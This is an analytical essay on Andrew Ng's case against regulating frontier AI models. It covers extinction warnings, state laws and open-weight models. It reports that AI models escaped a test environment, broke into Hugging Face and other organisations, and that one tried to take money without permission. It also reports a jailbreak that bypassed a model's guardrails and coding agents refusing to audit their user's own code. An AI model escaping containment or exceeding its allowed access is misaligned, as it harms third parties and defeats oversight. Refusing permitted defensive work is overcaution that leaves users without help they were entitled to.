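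On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A Wall Street Journal reporter told Twin Cities PBS that Coxon's post drew wide attention because he "no longer has skin in the game", though that depends on whether he kept any shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed him publicly. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

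Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios notes that many people took Hubinger's post for either a gaffe or marketing. Telling investors that your company can't control what it's building would be strange marketing. Yet Ng's theory about entrepreneurs predicts something like it. This is a weakness, because if reassuring and alarming statements both count as marketing, nothing a company says could be evidence against the theory.

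Another Anthropic employee, quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that developers who fear extinction keep building the technology because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win. In his account, the profit motive explains why they build it, not why they warn about it.

The evidence on Christiano is mixed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) describes him as having long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and end up safe, so he has become more worried. He issued his September warning as he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee, which gives him something of a stake. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Amodei denies having sought a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His denial isn't worth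 much by itself, since he is an interested party, and a large company could gain from costly rules even without a ban.

The published numbers are about different events, which makes the disagreement hard to measure:

| Who | What they were estimating | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | AI takes over and wipes out humanity | 100 years | 1 in 10 million |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
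| Hubinger | Human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Huang | AI "doomsday" | None given | 0% |

Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times Ng's, and it covers a period one tenth as long. If Hubinger believes what he wrote, exaggeration for money can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

### Why motive doesn't settle the question

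A warning is evidence of danger if people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose you start with a 5 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous. A company that profits from fear might issue warnings with 90 percent probability if the danger were real and 80 percent if it weren't. Its warning should then raise your estimate only to about 5.6 percent. If Ng is right about company incentives, you can more or less ignore what companies say, but you still have no reason to lower your estimate below 5 percent.

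Someone who has something to lose by speaking up might have a 50 percent chance of warning if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 21 percent that the danger is real. That's why Hinton's departure from Google matters. These inputs are invented, and sincere people can be wrong.

Ng would have a stronger argument if he pointed to selection effects instead of greed. People who already fear AI are more likely to join an alignment team, so it isn't surprising that the head of one is worried. Hubinger's belief could be completely honest and still tell us little about what an average person with the same knowledge would conclude.

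The test should also apply to Ng. Heavy rules on AI models could raise costs for AI Fund's start-ups, and DeepLearning.AI needs people to want to learn about AI. In his October 2023 letter, *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, he wrote that talk of extinction had made high school students on Kira Learning's courses apprehensive about AI. He disclosed that Kira is an AI Fund company, so the fear he criticised was putting off students at one of his own companies.

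Ng also joined the board of Amazon in April 2024. Amazon sells computing power to AI developers and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. If Anthropic's warnings raise its value, Amazon's shareholders benefit. His interests are therefore mixed, though most of them favour calm and light regulation. In the 2024 letter he encouraged people to be open about their motives and gave his own as support for the AI community and open source, but he didn't mention his investments. None of this makes him wrong about extinction, just as Anthropic's share price doesn't make Hubinger wrong.

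### Has the extinction message failed?

In March 2026 Ng wrote another letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He said he respected people who sincerely fear extinction, but objected to groups that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He cited a large study by "a UK group" that tested alarming messages, and concluded that the extinction message "has largely failed." Messages about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act.

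Ng didn't name the study, but it was probably work by the Seismic Foundation, whose researchers published a very similar result in November 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper supports Ng's complaint about tactics to a fair extent, since it recommends campaigning on everyday worries to build demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. But Trippenbach and colleagues think those larger risks are real, and they cite polls in which about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, so people can believe in the danger without acting on it.

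The phrase "largely failed" looked out of date by September 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, cited by Our World in Data, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, whereas a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence.

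Lichtenberg suggests that the timing helped, because the public had already turned against data centres. He also points out that ideas, true or false, can spread simply because people keep hearing them, so 100 million views don't show that Coxon is right.

Who delivers the warning also seems to matter. In an American test described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Engagious rewrote the script around the Hugging Face break-in once its full extent was known. Respondents supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

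Ng's two claims about the message are hard to reconcile. If extinction was the least effective thing to tell the public, someone who only wanted attention or donations should have talked about children and jobs. He could reply that the money didn't come from the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on getting elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, so an unpopular message could still pay the salaries of people who worked on it. That's a reasonable account of how the non-profits grew, but it doesn't explain why the donors were worried.

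## Why does he oppose regulating frontier models, and what do critics answer?

Ng bases his case against regulating frontier models on the distinction between a technology, which has many uses, and an application, which is built for a particular purpose. In his 2023 Senate statement, he used the electric motor as an example of a technology. A blender or an electric car that contains the motor is an application. A regulator can list the ways a blender might hurt someone and write rules to prevent them, but doing that for a motor is much harder without knowing what it will go into.

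Ng compares an AI model to a motor. He says that a model engineers are still testing in a company's data centre is "essentially a piece of math", and that it becomes an application when they use it to build something like a diagnostic tool.

For the same reason, Ng objects to compute thresholds, which trigger legal requirements based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power an armed drone or the machinery in a bioweapons lab, so governments regulate weapons rather than horsepower. Similarly, small and large models can both give bad medical advice.

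Ng does want a good deal of regulation. He told the senators that medical devices and self-driving cars should be safe and that lending software shouldn't discriminate. He wanted a company's duties to grow with its reach, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100. He also wanted Congress to make the largest platforms share data with government agencies, academics and journalists. He wrote that even YouTube's employees were not broadly aware that its recommendation engine was amplifying hateful content. Finally, he asked for more money for agencies such as NIST, which sets US technical standards, so they could write realistic risk scenarios and estimate the odds of each.

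Jensen Huang holds a similar view. He said at King Charles's AI meeting in September 2026 that lawmakers should regulate products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*).

### From the 2023 order to the SB 1047 veto

The threshold Ng criticised in the Senate came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that critics found the number arbitrary. It likened AI to a newly invented hammer, and the critics' view to the idea that it's better to punish assault than to license hammers. But the threshold only triggered reports to the government and didn't stop anyone from training a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

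Ng made the same distinction about the draft EU AI Act in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). He called the draft thoughtful about applications such as software that sorts job applicants, but objected to its reporting duties for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on.

Ng fought hardest against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Its thresholds were 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, according to The Batch's *Innovation Can't Win*. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng warned that the bill could make developers liable if someone used their model to cause, say, $500 million in damage. He argued that if motor makers were liable for guided bombs that used their motors, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. He said no one knew how to build a model that people couldn't misuse, because users could strip the safety training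 from open models and trick closed ones.

In July, Ng criticized the bill in more detail in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He objected that developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, what harms their models might cause, when leading researchers weren't sure. A new Frontier Model Division with a five-person board could also charge developers fees and change the threshold for fine-tuned models. Ng thought the division would be a great target for lobbyists.

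Some of these objections were good, and legislators addressed several of them. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* describes a series of amendments that weakened the bill to answer its critics, and many of the last ones came from Anthropic. Ng still opposed the final version, which dropped the perjury penalty and the new division but kept a board.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. "We won!" Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, and he praised Newsom for wanting regulation based on evidence. But according to the California State Senate, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models after the veto, and within a year he signed a law regulating them, based partly on the group's recommendations.

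### Harm before there is an application

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the Senate forum nearly the opposite advice. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argued that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He admitted that "safe" was too vague a standard, so he proposed starting with proofs that a system won't cross certain red lines, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers.

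Russell also thought it far better to prepare early and find there was time to spare than to prepare too late. Someone who shares Ng's timeline can still accept this, because Russell is comparing how bad each mistake would be. Early rules also have a downside. In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, a letter of July 2025, Ng argued that lobbyists are most likely to get anti-competitive rules passed while a technology is new and poorly understood.

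Russell's own proposals show how hard it is to write good rules early. Nobody knows how to produce the proofs he would require for today's large models, so his requirement, taken literally, would halt releases. He also wanted every copy of an open-source system to contain code that let a regulator shut it down, but a determined user could remove that code.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 cast doubt on the motor analogy. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes that OpenAI had removed its models' guardrails for the test they escaped from, and that one of them was not yet public. Anthropic then investigated its own tests and found that several Claude models had hacked three organisations, starting as early as April. One of the models tried to access money without permission.

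These models were in roughly the state Ng had described to the senators as a piece of maths in a data centre. Unlike a motor on a test bench, however, they could get out of their test environment and break into other systems.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Ng described the episode as "users of a closed model" unintentionally launching a cyberattack. If OpenAI's testers count as users, perhaps a hacking test counts as an application, and his distinction between models and applications still holds. But any rules for that application would govern how developers contain powerful models before release, which is a large part of what supporters of frontier regulation want.

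His reach-based proposal also doesn't cover this case, because an unreleased model has no public users. Reach is a sensible measure of risk for disinformation, which needs an audience, but a hacking agent can do harm without one. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter or so, which would cover unreleased models. She expects commercial pressure to rush any test that a company must finish before a launch.

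Ng's argument about compute is stronger, because compute is a crude proxy for danger. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Regulators could use it to decide who must run tests, and then rely on the results. The tests can be informative, at least for hacking. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) writes that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI itself uses capability levels. In August it disclosed that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity tier of its safety framework, according to Fortune's *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (2026).

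In *The AI slowdown is coming*, Hashim mentions a rival to the motor analogy from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who proposes that AI companies face liability rules like those for people who keep wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. This analogy fits an escaped AI agent much better than the motor analogy does, but it fits less well when a criminal deliberately misuses a model, which was Ng's main worry about SB 1047.

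### The laws that passed

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is milder than SB 1047. According to MultiState (2025), SB 53 applies to models above a compute threshold and puts the heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

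| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Status | Ng's comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above compute and cost thresholds | Safety assessments, ability to shut a model down, possible liability | Vetoed in 2024 | Opposed |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, mainly those with $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Apparently none |
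| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 | Opposed the 2025 bill before its final amendments |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Apparently none |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports | In force | Opposed duties on foundation models in 2023 |

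The revenue thresholds partly address Ng's concern for newcomers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added a threshold to SB 53, initially $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. But start-ups also depend on open-weight models from bigger companies, which might stop releasing them if the legal risk grew. SB 53 seems unlikely to cause that, since it mostly requires disclosure.

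SB 53 resembles Ng's 2023 request for more transparency from the organisations with the largest reach. After the SB 1047 veto, he also listed greater transparency of AI models as worth working on. But SB 53 requires developers to disclose information about their models and safety practices, whereas he mostly wanted to know how products were affecting their users.

In his July 2025 letter, Ng wrote that New York's RAISE Act placed "ambiguous and unreasonable requirements on model builders" and would hamper open source without making anyone meaningfully safer. He was discussing the bill that the legislature had passed in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December, and *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) shows that the amendments brought it closer to SB 53. His criticism may therefore not apply to the final law. The Carnegie Endowment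 (2026) also argues that the two laws fit together, so they don't add to the patchwork of conflicting state rules that he fears.

Other critics think SB 53 is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law requires no independent check of a company's commitments, and that a company could comply by publishing a plan to do almost nothing. The group preferred the unamended RAISE bill because it required reasonable safety protocols. Ng had objected to similar wording in SB 1047, since a developer can't know what a future jury will consider reasonable. It would be hard to satisfy both sides, because a law that only requires companies to publish their plans is clear but weak, and strengthening it by judging the plans would require a standard that people can argue about.

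The EU has gone further. Constantin points out that one recital of the AI Act lists risks Ng takes seriously, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, alongside loss of control, which he dismisses. The act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so European law still uses a compute threshold.

Ng wants Congress to stop American states from passing such laws. He was disappointed in July 2025 when it dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, though he conceded that ten years might have been too long and suggested two. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. In March 2026, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he backed a White House proposal for federal law to override state limits on AI development. Under the proposal,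 states would keep control of zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI.

He worries that one state's bad law could hold back development everywhere. That's a fair concern, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. But overriding state laws without a federal replacement would leave frontier models with hardly any safety rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised Frontier Act would instead set a federal floor. A floor normally lets states add stricter rules, and California proposed some that same month, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs.

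### Do open models and easier bug-hunting favour defenders?

Ng's other main reason for opposing regulation of the models is that he thinks restrictions make people less safe, especially restrictions on open-weight models. He cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models from American providers, but the models' guardrails blocked the malicious code it needed to submit. It then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model it could run on its own machines without sending sensitive logs to anyone else.

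Ng describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. He asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to check his team's own software for security flaws. Both refused to complete the job, so the team used open models.

These cases are strong evidence that clumsy guardrails hurt defenders, but weaker evidence for open weights, because closed developers could give verified defenders fuller access. Anthropic already does this with its Mythos model for a group of critical infrastructure companies. But a small firm may never get into such a group, and it can download GLM 5.2 today.

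Critics answer that attackers can download open models too. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that someone with a model's weights can always find a way around its trained-in guardrails. The Center for AI Safety adds that developers have very little control over open models after release, and argues that attackers generally have the advantage. For example, if someone released a deadly pathogen, AI could help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

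Openness is riskier in biology than in software, where a patch can go out within hours. Ng told the Senate that making a bioweapon would remain hard even with AI, and that drug companies creating many cures quickly and cheaply would be an early warning. That warning could come late, because drugs, unlike weapons, have to go through years of trials.

In 2023 he claimed that when software flaws become easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender", who can fix them. He made an exception for unequal fights, such as a nation state attacking a regional bank. By June 2026 he was more cautious. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he wrote that better bug-hunting would be a good thing "eventually", and that until then governments should help shorten the period in which attackers can exploit unfixed flaws.

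The figures for 2026 fit the later version better. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* counts more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of them, but because that share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

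Well-funded defenders can fix many flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Elsewhere, many flaws are still waiting to be fixed. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Only about 4 percent were fixed, although some of the reports may have been recent.

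Also in October, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and its maintainers rushed out fixes (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Five days later, attacks had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

Finding flaws faster isn't enough if attackers speed up as well. Suppose a typical site installs a fix 60 days after a flaw becomes public, and attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit it. The site is exposed for 30 days. If AI helps the site install the fix in 30 days but lets attackers exploit the flaw in one, the site is still exposed for 29 days.

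### Did hype mislead policy?

In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI that called for stronger cyber defences and set up a voluntary scheme for labs to share models with the government. Ng found it "a close call", but on balance a reasonable compromise. He still feared overregulation, which he compared to the hundreds of hours of training that many states require of professional hair braiders.

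Ng wrote that cybersecurity concerns, not hype, drove this order after Mythos had made a big advance in finding flaws automatically, and that "there is actually a legitimate risk" this time. This is a significant concession, because the danger came from what a model could do, before anyone had built it into a particular product, and Ng accepted a policy aimed at the developers of such models. He presumably found the policy easier to accept because it was voluntary.

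The export controls of the same month fit his complaint better. Amazon told officials about a jailbreak that could get around the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and expose its hacking abilities. Axios reports that Anthropic then got 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. The government required a licence for any foreign national to use the models, including those on Anthropic's staff, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials lifted the controls about two weeks later.

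Ng opposed the export controls but thought Anthropic had helped bring them on itself. He argued that if a company markets its product by suggesting it is something like a bomb, the government becomes more likely to believe the company and restrict exports.

That may be part of the explanation, but the immediate trigger was a specific technical problem reported by Amazon, where Ng sits on the board. Officials might have reacted the same way to a developer that had never mentioned catastrophe.

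Talk of extinction seems to have had little influence on American law before that. Ng wrote in 2023 that the subject tended to make senior US officials roll their eyes, and in 2025 that the Senate forum had come to dismiss fears of an AI takeover. He thought the EU took extinction more seriously, but wrote that European regulators later relaxed parts of the AI Act. The state laws cover models that evade their developers' control, as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes, but they address that risk mainly through disclosure.

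Critics of the export controls say the problem is the lack of a proper process. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that things felt "very ad hoc". Kahn describes a licensing regime that officials deny exists, though they seem to be making up its rules as they go. Toner wants a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability.

Ng advises governments that are unsure of striking the right balance to slow down, because he thinks no regulation is often better than too much. In June 2026, the United States had almost no binding federal rules for frontier models, but officials still intervened. They used existing export powers, and two of the world's most capable models went offline everywhere.
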